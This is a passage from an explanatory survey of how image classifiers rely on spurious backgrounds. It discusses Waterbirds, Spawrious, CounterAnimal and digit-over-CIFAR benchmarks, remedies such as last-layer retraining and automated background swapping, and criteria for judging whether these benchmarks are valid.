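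Some of that knowledge of birds may come from ImageNet, which has dozens of bird classes, rather than from Waterbirds. So Kirichenko and colleagues also trained smaller networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. One half of each image was an MNIST digit, the misleading cue, and the other half was the true cue. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks scored 0% on mismatched pairs. The researchers could still recover the true cue from the networks' internal features when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but they had much less success when it was a CIFAR-10 car or truck. When 1% of the training images were counterexamples, they could recover the true cue in all three cases.

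As a remedy, they keep the trained network and replace only the last layer, which turns the internal features into scores. They train the new layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from all four groups. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while the weighted average fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

They repeated this test on ImageNet-9, starting from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. With its last layer trained on the original photographs, the model scored 92% on objects over black backgrounds and 86% on Mixed-Rand. Retraining the last layer on Mixed-Rand images improved both scores significantly. Adding original photographs to the retraining set also kept most of the accuracy on ordinary images.

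Like GroupDRO, last-layer retraining needs images that break the link between background and label. In tests by Roder and Schweighofer, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 90.7% to 15.1% without the rare groups, well below that of ordinary training. The network may still have learned features of the birds, but no training image separated them from features of the background.

### Spawrious: images generated whole

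For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated complete pictures instead of cutting and pasting. Their program filled in a template with a dog breed, fur colour, pose, location and time of day, and sent the description to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. A captioning model then described each picture, and the program discarded those whose captions lacked key words such as "dog". The final 152,064 images show four breeds (bulldog, dachshund, labrador and corgi) in six settings (desert, jungle, dirt, snow, beach and mountain).

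Generated images have no pasted edges for a network to detect, but a researcher can't place exactly the same dog in two settings, and the generator may draw a labrador differently in snow and on a beach.

Spawrious links dog breeds to settings in two ways, each at three levels of difficulty. In the one-to-one version, each breed appears in its own setting in 97% of the images in one training group and 87% in the other. The remaining images show all four breeds in a shared setting. The test images show the breeds in other settings.

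The many-to-many version links pairs of breeds to pairs of settings. On the hardest split, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on beaches and in snow during training, and labradors and corgis only in mountains and deserts. The test images swap the two pairs of settings. During training, a network can use the setting to narrow the answer to two breeds, but it has to use the dog's appearance to choose between them. It therefore learns something about dogs without ever needing to tell a bulldog from a labrador. If it kept using the setting to narrow the answer, it would get every test image wrong.

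Lynch and colleagues compared six training methods, all of which reached 98–99% accuracy on images that kept the training link between object and background. On the hardest split, a ResNet-50 got 58.7% with ordinary training and 68.9% with the best method. That split's difficulty is partly due to selection, because they chose the splits by how badly ordinary training did on them.

Roder and Schweighofer exceeded that ceiling in their 2026 experiments. Ordinary training with a ResNet-50 reached at least 74.9% on every many-to-many split, and the best methods reached at least 85.7%. The Spawrious paper and its published code label different splits as hard, but the new scores are higher than the earlier ones on all three. Ordinary training probably scored higher than before because the training recipe was different.

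### Swapping backgrounds automatically

Xiao and colleagues had already shown that training on random backgrounds reduces the gap, but it requires masks for the whole training set. Automated Background Swapping, which Roder and Schweighofer published in June 2026, needs only a few hundred rough ones. It works in three steps:

1. A small network divides each image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and predicts which ones contain the object. For Waterbirds, one person labelled 287 images by hand to train it, which took a little over four hours. For the other datasets, the researchers made 400 rough masks with SAM3, a general-purpose segmentation model.
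2. An image-filling model paints over the hole to make a complete background.
3. During training, the program rotates, resizes and shifts each object and pastes it onto a randomly chosen background.

The network in the first step produces two masks with different thresholds. The strict mask keeps the old background out of the cut-out, and the generous mask keeps pieces of the object out of the background. To choose a background, the program picks a class at random and then a background from that class. The backgrounds don't have to be labeled as land or water, because class and background are closely correlated in the training data.

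The table gives worst-group accuracies.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best competing method | Automated Background Swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, rare groups removed | 33.4% | 79.1% | 92.2% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one, easy | 89.1% | 93.3% | 88.9% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one, medium | 34.5% | 70.4% | 72.5% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one, hard | 71.7% | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many, easy | 81.1% | 89.5% | 92.6% |
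| Spawrious, many-to-many, medium | 50.7% | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many, hard | 51.3% | 66.7% | 64.3% |
| Spurious Vehicles | 9.5% | 87.5% | 87.2% |

Spurious Vehicles is their own synthetic dataset of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in four surroundings, with a many-to-many link between vehicle type and surroundings. On most rows the closest competitor is a 2021 method by Chang and colleagues, which also alters foregrounds and backgrounds but needs detailed masks for every training image. Outside Waterbirds, the two methods are usually within a few points of each other. So the large gains over ordinary training seem to come from giving the network the object's location, and the newer method's main advantage is that it needs much less labelling. It didn't help on the easy one-to-one split.

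The quality of the masks matters more than the quality of the painted background. Masks that included some area around the bird did little harm, but masks that missed parts of the bird lowered accuracy sharply. Using the photograph's average colour instead of the image-filling model lowered accuracy by only about two points.

Roder and Schweighofer used ordinary validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, to avoid using information about the backgrounds. On Waterbirds, this precaution works only if the validation set is skewed like the training set. The standard validation set is balanced, so even ordinary accuracy on it favours a network that relies on the bird.

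### CLIP and other vision-language models

CLIP learns from hundreds of millions of captioned images to give each image and its caption similar embeddings. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with phrases such as "a photo of a vulture" and picks the closest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because the model gets no further training on the task. Nobody sets the link between background and label, so a background test measures links that CLIP picked up from the web, and the researcher has to find them.

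Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, looked for spurious features in ordinary wildlife photographs. They collected photographs from the website iNaturalist, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and tested one version of CLIP on the photographs. They kept a class if its accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. Within each class, photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the easy group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the hard group. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animal. For vultures, accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

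| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to select the photographs) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
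| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

The model used to select the photographs lost the most accuracy, as expected, because the selection picked out its failures. The other CLIP models also lost accuracy, so the pattern isn't limited to one model. More training data didn't reliably help, but carefully filtered data such as DataComp did.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that ImageNet-trained networks are more robust than CLIP on these photographs. The comparison is biased against CLIP because they searched for backgrounds that lower CLIP's accuracy. A search for backgrounds that lower ConvNeXt's accuracy might well have given the opposite ranking. They also tested two chat-style models that use CLIP to process images, with 20 possible answers instead of 1,000. LLaVA-1.5 dropped ten points, from 40.1% to 30.1%, losing a quarter of its accuracy. The paper reports identical CLIP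 scores for the 20-answer and 1,000-answer tests, so its comparison of these models with CLIP is doubtful.

In natural photographs, other things can change along with the background, which pasting was meant to prevent. A vulture in a tree, for example, may also be partly hidden or in a different pose. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) checked this by replacing the backgrounds in CounterAnimal with grey and cropping to the animal. For two strong CLIP models, the gaps of around 10 and 6 points stayed nearly the same, so the background pixels can't be the whole cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the easy and hard groups. Its dataset, COVAR, starts from one image per class and changes the background, viewpoint, scale or position separately, which allows a cleaner test of 18 CLIP variants.

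*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* makes CounterAnimal more like a digit benchmark by showing each animal on only one kind of background in training and including the reversed pairings in the test. This measures whether a classifier trained on top of a vision-language model learns a new shortcut, which a zero-shot test can't measure.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests 15 models that answer questions about pictures. It covers 124 misleading patterns, and even the best model often relied on them. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped with patterns that weren't in the training data, but lowered the models' overall performance.

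More recent zero-shot scores come from Roder and Schweighofer:

| Model | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, all images | Spawrious, worst group, range over six splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | 31.5% | 60.0% | 79.6–92.4% |
| SAM3 | 38.0% | 64.1% | 51.2–64.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 70.6% | 86.5% | 72.8–85.7% |

Qwen3-VL was prompted to ignore the background, and did significantly worse without that instruction. CLIP's good results on Spawrious are weak evidence that it resists shortcuts, because it was never trained on the dataset's artificial links between breeds and backgrounds, and corgis aren't strongly associated with snow in images on the web.

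CLIP's poor result on Waterbirds is also ambiguous. The model may follow the background, or it may not connect a photograph of a sparrow with the unusual word "landbird". Separate scores for the four groups would help to tell these explanations apart. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives them for OpenAI's original CLIP, which recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water. The background clearly affects accuracy, but the worst group's score is far above 31.5%, so the choice of model and wording must matter a great deal.

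### Model size: more use of the background, less harm from it

In the Delft experiments, the two larger networks still relied on the background at values of N where LeNet had largely stopped doing so, although training problems made that result hard to interpret. In tests with photographs of real objects, larger networks mostly rely less on the background than smaller ones.

In *Time for a Background Check!* (2020), Sehwag, Oak and colleagues tested 32 networks on 31,801 ImageNet photographs. When they covered the object with a white patch, ResNet-18 still classified 0.89% of the photographs correctly, and a much larger ResNeXt-101 classified 5.88% correctly. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. When they kept the object and replaced the background with white or a texture, all the networks lost accuracy, but the stronger ones lost less. Xiao and colleagues also found, on ImageNet-9,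 that stronger networks were better at classifying from the background alone and lost less accuracy when the background was changed.

The two results are compatible if the effects of object and background on a network's score add together, as they nearly do on Waterbirds. Suppose the object adds 3 to a small network's score and the background adds 4, while in a large network the object adds 9 and the background 6. The background has a larger effect in the large network, but a misleading background outweighs the object only in the small one.

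Part of the rise from 0.89% to 5.88% may instead come from foreground that the boxes missed. Sehwag and colleagues note that this sometimes happens, for example when a picture shows several ants and the boxes cover only some of them. They compare networks with one another to cancel out such errors, but a stronger network is also better at recognising an ant that was missed.

Their strongest networks also had far more training data, so size alone may not explain the trend. The CLIP models in CounterAnimal are better evidence because several of different sizes were trained on the same LAION-2B images. Among these, the drop in accuracy shrank from 20.0 points for the smallest model to 10.6 for the largest. On Spawrious, moving from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50 raised the average accuracy of ordinary training from 63.1% to 70.2%, but one of the six training methods did worse with the larger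 network.

These results don't directly contradict the Delft result. ImageNet and the web contain many pictures of animals in unusual places, from which a larger network can learn that the background is unreliable, but the Delft training sets contain no such exceptions. The many-to-many splits of Spawrious also lack them, and the larger ResNet still did better there, but both ResNets had already learned about dogs from ImageNet. The LeNets and wide residual networks had to learn their digits from the confounded images.

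### What the photographs have in common with the digits

In both kinds of benchmark, networks score well when the background agrees with the label and much worse when it doesn't, and a misleading background does more harm than a missing one. The Waterbirds network trained with a perfect link between bird type and background got 38.4% on its worst group with land and water backgrounds and 94% on grey. That difference of about 56 points is much larger than the 25.5 points between shuffled and new photographs in Hidayat's ensemble at N = 4. Pretraining probably increases the difference, since a pretrained network can recognize birds well once the background is removed.

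All four digit theses concentrate on backgrounds that always match the class, so Waterbirds is also useful for showing what happens when some don't. Raising the share of training images with a matching background from 95% to 100% lowered worst-group accuracy by 35 points, about twice as much as raising it from 50% to 95%. A few training images with mismatched backgrounds can therefore make a large difference, at least for a pretrained network.

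The effect of N has not been tested with photographs of real objects. Waterbirds, Spawrious and ImageNet-9 all link a class to a kind of scene, and none limits each class to a fixed number of background pictures. The effects of squared error and of averaging several networks, which were large for digits at some values of N, would also need testing on real objects. A researcher could use the bird masks in Waterbirds to give each type of bird its own N background photographs, drawn at random from both land and water scenes, and train the same network from scratch and from ImageNet weights. If the pretrained network switched from relying on the background to relying on the bird at a much smaller N than the network trained from scratch, that would suggest that what a network has already learned about the object matters as much as how many backgrounds it has to memorise.

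## Judging whether a result can be trusted

An error gap is evidence of background reliance only if nothing else explains it. Carefully splitting the training and test data prevents leaks between them, and the seen-shuffle test separates the effect of losing the background cue from the effect of unfamiliar backgrounds. A result can still mislead if the images are flawed or the benchmark doesn't measure what its users think it does.

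### Digits that a brightness threshold can find

In Hidayat's images, every pixel of the digit is pure black, with a value of exactly 0 in all three colour channels. Few pixels in a photograph are that dark, so a program that kept only the pure black pixels would recover most digits nearly intact. A network can learn a similar rule. If it then does well on new photographs, it may have learned only that the digits have a colour that is rare in photographs, which would not help it find a brown dog on brown grass. Nouwens's results give this some support, since results on new photographs were best for digits in magenta, a rare colour, and the learned masks seemed to rely on brightness.

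This flaw casts more doubt on good scores than on bad ones. If a network relies on the background at N = 1, its failure is, if anything, more striking, because a simple threshold would isolate the digit. But before crediting a training method with separating objects from backgrounds, a researcher should test the threshold itself by keeping every pure black pixel as part of the digit, replacing everything else with a blank background, and classifying the result with a network trained on plain digits. If this scores as well as the new method, the benchmark can't show that the method does anything more sophisticated. Giving each digit a random colour, in both training and testing, would defeat the threshold.

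Objects pasted into photographs can have rough edges and the wrong lighting, and *When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also lists unnatural sizes and positions. The paper avoids pasting by rendering household scenes with a 3D game engine. Its 15,773 images show 36 kinds of object in normal and abnormal situations, such as a mug floating 25 centimetres above its support or a microwave in a bathroom. The engine draws the object and room together, so the object has the room's lighting and no cut edge. However, a model trained on photographs may do worse on all rendered images, so only the difference in performance between normal and abnormal scenes measures the effect of context.

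A high score on "background-only" images doesn't show that the classifier relied on the background if the object's outline is still visible. In one version of ImageNet-9, a black silhouette covers the object. Hidayat makes digits the same way, and LeNet classifies most of them correctly at large N, so a silhouette can be enough to identify the object.

### Conflicting cues and missing cues

In the seen-shuffle test, the digit indicates one label and the background another. The best-known test with conflicting cues comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Convolutional networks mostly classified these images by texture, while people mostly classified them by shape, and many researchers concluded that such networks are biased towards texture.

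Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The "texture" in those images also included colour and pieces of outline, and it covered the whole picture, including the area around the object. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. When two cues conflict, a network can also follow the more prominent one even if it depends more on the other in ordinary images. Images with pasted digits have a similar imbalance, because a typical digit covers about 150 of the 1,024 pixels and the photograph fills the rest.

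Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, using 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles. Using a 6-by-6 grid disrupted local shape as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. The table gives accuracy after each change as a percentage of accuracy on the unchanged photographs.

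| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The paper concludes that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. Comparisons between columns are less reliable than comparisons between rows, because shape and texture weren't suppressed equally. By the paper's measurements, the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information, whereas the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture. The shape column would therefore show larger losses even for a network that used both cues equally. Other ways of suppressing each cue gave similar patterns, which is some reassurance.

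They also acknowledge that suppression never removes a cue completely, that shuffling adds its own block edges, and that some pretrained models may have an advantage because they were trained with similar distortions.

Redundancy is a bigger problem for measuring background reliance. If the digit and the background are each enough for a correct answer, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so both appear unused. Suppose three networks add up evidence as in the earlier examples. In network A, the strokes add 6 to the score of their digit, and a familiar photograph adds 4 to the score of the digit it was linked to. In network B, the strokes add 3 and the photograph adds 4. In network C, the strokes add 6 and the photograph adds nothing.

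| Test image | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit on a misleading photograph | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| Digit on plain grey | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Training photograph without a digit | Predicts the linked digit | Predicts the linked digit | No preference |

With only the conflict test, network A would appear not to use the background, although it does. With only the background-removal test, all three networks would appear not to use it. A paper that reports only one of these tests therefore supports a narrower claim than "the network doesn't use the background". Pasted digits suit all three tests because the benchmark's maker can remove the whole background or the whole digit without leaving a trace.

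### When the background carries real information

The background in a pasted-digit benchmark is meaningless by design, but in ordinary photographs it often helps identify the object. An object in the air is more likely to be an aeroplane than a pig, as Bomatter and colleagues point out, so a classifier that ignores the sky doesn't use helpful evidence.

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that removing a spurious cue can do harm even when the object alone determines the correct answer. In their simplest case, the correct answer is *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂, where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are properties of the object, and the spurious cue is *s* = *z*₁ + α*z*₂. The only training example has *z*₁ = 1, *z*₂ = 0, *s* = 1 and *y* = 2.

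Many sets of weights would fit the training data, and the model takes the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without the cue, the weights are 2 on *z*₁ and 0 on *z*₂. With the cue, they are 1 on *z*₁ and 1 on *s*, which on new data gives *z*₁ + *s* = 2*z*₁ + α*z*₂. The model's output now depends on *z*₂, even though *z*₂ never varied in training. This is better than ignoring *z*₂ if α lies between 0 and 4, and worse if it lies outside that range. Whether removing the cue helps therefore depends on how the cue relates to properties that didn't vary in training, which can't be worked out from the strength of the link between cue and label alone.

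Another test used pairs of MNIST digits. The left digit was the target, and the right digit matched it 90% of the time.

| Accuracy with 1,000 labelled images | All pairs | Matching pairs | Mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the cue | 92.7% | 96.6% | 53.4% |
| Without the cue | 92.1% | 94.8% | 64.1% |

The first network received the right-hand digit's label as an extra input, and the second did not. Removing this cue lowered overall accuracy by 0.6 points and raised accuracy on mismatched pairs by 10.7 points. Both networks still saw both digits, which explains why the second remained 30 points worse on mismatched pairs. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what happens when someone removes a background from the image itself.

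Removing the cue is most justified when it may come to mislead the classifier. When Khani and Liang set the extra label to its most harmful value for each image, the accuracy of the network that used the label fell to 47.3%, while the network without it stayed at 92.1%. They also recovered the 0.6 points lost by removing the cue, by having the first network label 50,000 more images and also training a network without the cue on those labels.

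How much removing a spurious feature helps or hurts accuracy depends on the amount of training data. Khani and Liang found that the gap between their two networks shrank as the training set grew. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on Colored MNIST, where colour is misleading at test time. A network trained without colour beat one trained normally by 13 points with 500 training images (82.0% against 69.0%) and by 3 points with 2,000.

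Bomatter and colleagues take a middle course, keeping the context but limiting its influence. One part of their network sees only a crop of the object and another sees the whole image. The network makes one prediction from the object alone and another from both, then combines them:

final prediction = *p* × (object alone) + (1 − *p*) × (object and context)

where *p* is the network's estimate of how confident the object-only prediction is. A clear mug in mid-air stays a mug, and a blurred shape on a desk can borrow evidence from the desk. They report better results than earlier models in unusual contexts. The method needs a box around the object, though, and it depends on *p* being low when the object really is unclear.

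Some cues are informative and still wrong to use. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, a 2025 article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a classifier for collapsed lungs that responded to chest tubes. Doctors insert the tube after the diagnosis, so the cue is reliable for treated patients but absent for those who most need the classifier. Removing it could lower average accuracy and still be the right decision. A paper that recommends removing backgrounds should report how this affects accuracy on ordinary images and explain why the link between background and label would fail in use. Digit benchmarks can't supply either, because their backgrounds carry no real information about the digit.

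### Whether benchmarks agree

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that benchmarks often rank remedies in quite different orders, though they should roughly agree if they measure the same weakness. In published scores for 22 training methods, last-layer retraining came first on Waterbirds and second to last on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different contexts.

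They propose that a valid benchmark should meet three conditions:

- Ordinary training does clearly worse on some groups of images than on others.
- Different methods get different worst-group scores.
- The benchmark ranks methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agrees less with dissimilar ones.

The third condition requires a measure of similarity. They use

K = log [ P(worst-group labels | reweighted network) / P(worst-group labels | ordinary network) ]

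where each P is the probability that a network gives to the correct labels of the worst test group. The reweighted network has the same design, but its training gives more weight to images from small groups. K is large when discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. Convergent validity, the score for the third condition, is high when agreement with other benchmarks falls quickly as their K values move apart. The two spreads below are standard deviations in percentage points.

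| Benchmark | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | K | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 12.65 | 5.31 | 1.32 | 0.41 |
| Colored MNIST | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 6.47 | 2.96 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| ImageNetBG | 0.65 | 2.16 | −0.01 | 0.03 |

ImageNetBG fails all three conditions. It uses the unchanged photographs from ImageNet-9 and is scored by worst-group accuracy, so its failure doesn't count against the background gap, which compares two sets of pasted images. It also fails the second condition only narrowly, with a spread of 2.16, while Animals vs. Plants passes with 2.96.

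Bell and colleagues built Animals vs. Plants to check their own method. It groups pictures by continent, which a network can hardly recognise from the pictures, so there is almost no shortcut to use. Accuracy still varied between groups by 6.47 points, which means uneven accuracy does not prove that a network used a shortcut.

Chiu, Chen and Ma (2022), in *Better May Not Be Fairer*, labelled the main background colour of every CIFAR-10 test photograph. Within a class, a ResNet-18 with over 90% overall accuracy did much worse on some background colours than on others, particularly for aeroplanes, birds and deer. Neither data augmentation nor ImageNet pretraining removed the differences. They argue that accuracy would be similar across colours if the network didn't rely on background colour. But an aeroplane against green is probably on the ground, seen from a different angle and partly hidden,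 which could also affect accuracy. Swapping the backgrounds would show how much of the difference is due to colour.

Waterbirds and Citybirds share the highest convergent validity, which also deserves some caution. Bell and colleagues made Citybirds by giving Waterbirds new urban and rural backgrounds. Two benchmarks that are almost copies will agree, which raises both scores.

They advise calculating K for a new dataset and using whichever method did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. On eight test datasets, the method chosen this way had worst-group accuracy between 3.6 points lower and 2.2 points higher than the method with the best average over all benchmarks. It was higher on six of the eight, so the rule is worth trying but far from reliable.

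### Accuracy on the line

Another check is to plot many models' accuracy on a benchmark's ordinary test images against their accuracy on its shifted ones. If the shift makes a shortcut misleading, models that rely on the shortcut more should score higher on the ordinary images and lower on the shifted ones. On many popular benchmarks, the two accuracies instead rise together along a line, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Some researchers take this as a sign that shortcuts seldom matter in practice.

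Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, conclude instead that the benchmarks don't test for shortcuts. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on a misleading cue, and show that the linear relationship between accuracy before and after the shift disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the datasets they audited, from the DomainBed and WILDS collections, still showed that relationship. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states a similar condition: the misleading correlation must reverse at test time or become much weaker relative to noise. Lynch and colleagues describe a WILDS dataset that doesn't meet this condition. The mix of labels in its satellite images differs by region, but the test images come from later years and don't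 reverse that pattern.

A benchmark can contain a shortcut even when models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), models trained on Colored MNIST showed this positive relation when few training labels were wrong and a negative one when many were, though the colour cue was present in both cases.

A line for the whole test set can also hide failures on parts of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for subsets of images on which the models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Any such search will turn up a few images by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain some of the subsets they found, which had a recognisable theme and made up more than half of the test set.

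All of these criteria favour benchmarks on which ordinary training fails. This makes sense for comparing remedies, but benchmarks chosen this way can't show how common shortcut reliance is.

### Applying the criteria to digits over CIFAR-10

Whether the Delft benchmark is valid depends on N. With squared error at N = 8, LeNet gets nearly everything right on matching backgrounds but often fails on mismatched ones, so the benchmark meets the first condition of Bell and colleagues. The benchmark also separates methods well, since shuffled-test accuracy varies by about 50 points depending on the loss and the number of networks. At N = 64, nearly every LeNet does well, so the benchmark shows little difference between methods.

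At N = 1, both ordinary training and the remedies fail badly. Hidayat's follow rate is close to 100% at small N, and ensembles don't lower it. The Delft results suggest that a benchmark can, in practice, fail to separate methods because all of them are too weak. Bell and colleagues mention this possibility but doubt that it matters.

K isn't meaningful on these data. With a shortcut strength of 1.0, the training set contains only the ten matching groups, all the same size, so reweighting gives them equal weights and the reweighted network is the same as the ordinary one. K is therefore about 0, which would wrongly suggest that the background causes no difficulty. Replacing the reweighted network with one trained on randomly assigned photographs would give a meaningful value.

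The line test also needs adapting, because nearly all the Delft networks score close to 100% in distribution and their scores hardly vary. The condition on the shift is easier to check. A seen-shuffle test in which no digit keeps its own background set completely reverses the link between digit and background, so Ye and colleagues' correlation shift is at its maximum.

Nobody has yet tested whether remedies rank in the same order on digits over CIFAR-10 as on Waterbirds or Spawrious. Lynch and colleagues call Colored MNIST over-simplistic because its cue is nothing like a complex natural background, but it meets all three of Bell and colleagues' conditions. A toy benchmark can evidently be useful for ranking methods without looking realistic. This may not hold for the Delft data, however, because they lack the training images that contradict the shortcut in Colored MNIST.

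### From small networks to large pretrained models

Hidayat warns that the results may not hold on real datasets and need further validation. Four features of the digit benchmarks make this a serious limitation for research on large pretrained models.

In the Delft experiments, the background always matches the label. Web images contain many exceptions, and even a few exceptions made a large difference on Waterbirds. The Delft figures may therefore greatly overstate how much a deployed model would rely on the background. Repeating the experiments at correlation strengths of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 would show how quickly the effect weakens at each N.

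The images in digit benchmarks are tiny, and the digit always sits in the middle at nearly the same size. The network never has to find the object, choose between several objects or recognise one that is half hidden. The background is probably most useful in those cases, so in this respect digit benchmarks may understate how much classifiers rely on it.

The networks are small and start from random weights. A pretrained model already has associations that nobody controlled, and fine-tuning can add new ones. Pasted digits measure only the associations that fine-tuning adds. Training recipes also matter a great deal, as Burgert and colleagues showed by testing two versions of ResNet-50. A ranking of architectures from one Delft recipe is unlikely to hold for models trained in a completely different way.

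Finally, the researcher already knows the cue in these benchmarks. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* argues that methods using group information suit simple cues that shift strongly, such as those in Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, but may not suit subtler shifts. Reducing a model's reliance on a known cue can also increase its reliance on an unknown one. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour as an input for predicting whether a celebrity wore lipstick, the model became slightly more sensitive to earrings.

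Classifiers may rely on cues that people can't recognize. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) kept 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 photograph, about 51 of 1,024, choosing those that best supported the network's own prediction. People couldn't find meaningful features in what was left, but the networks classified these images as accurately as the full ones, and slightly more confidently. The choice of pixels may have revealed the answer, because it depended on the predicted class. One ResNet-18 scored 94.8% on the pixels chosen for it, while a second ResNet-18, trained from a different random start, scored 25.8% on the same pixels. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that many different patterns in CIFAR-10 are enough to predict the label.

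Shuffling whole photographs behind a digit can reveal reliance on any background cue, including ones people can't see, because it changes everything behind the digit at once. When testing a deployed model, however, a researcher can swap only the parts of the image that someone has thought to separate.
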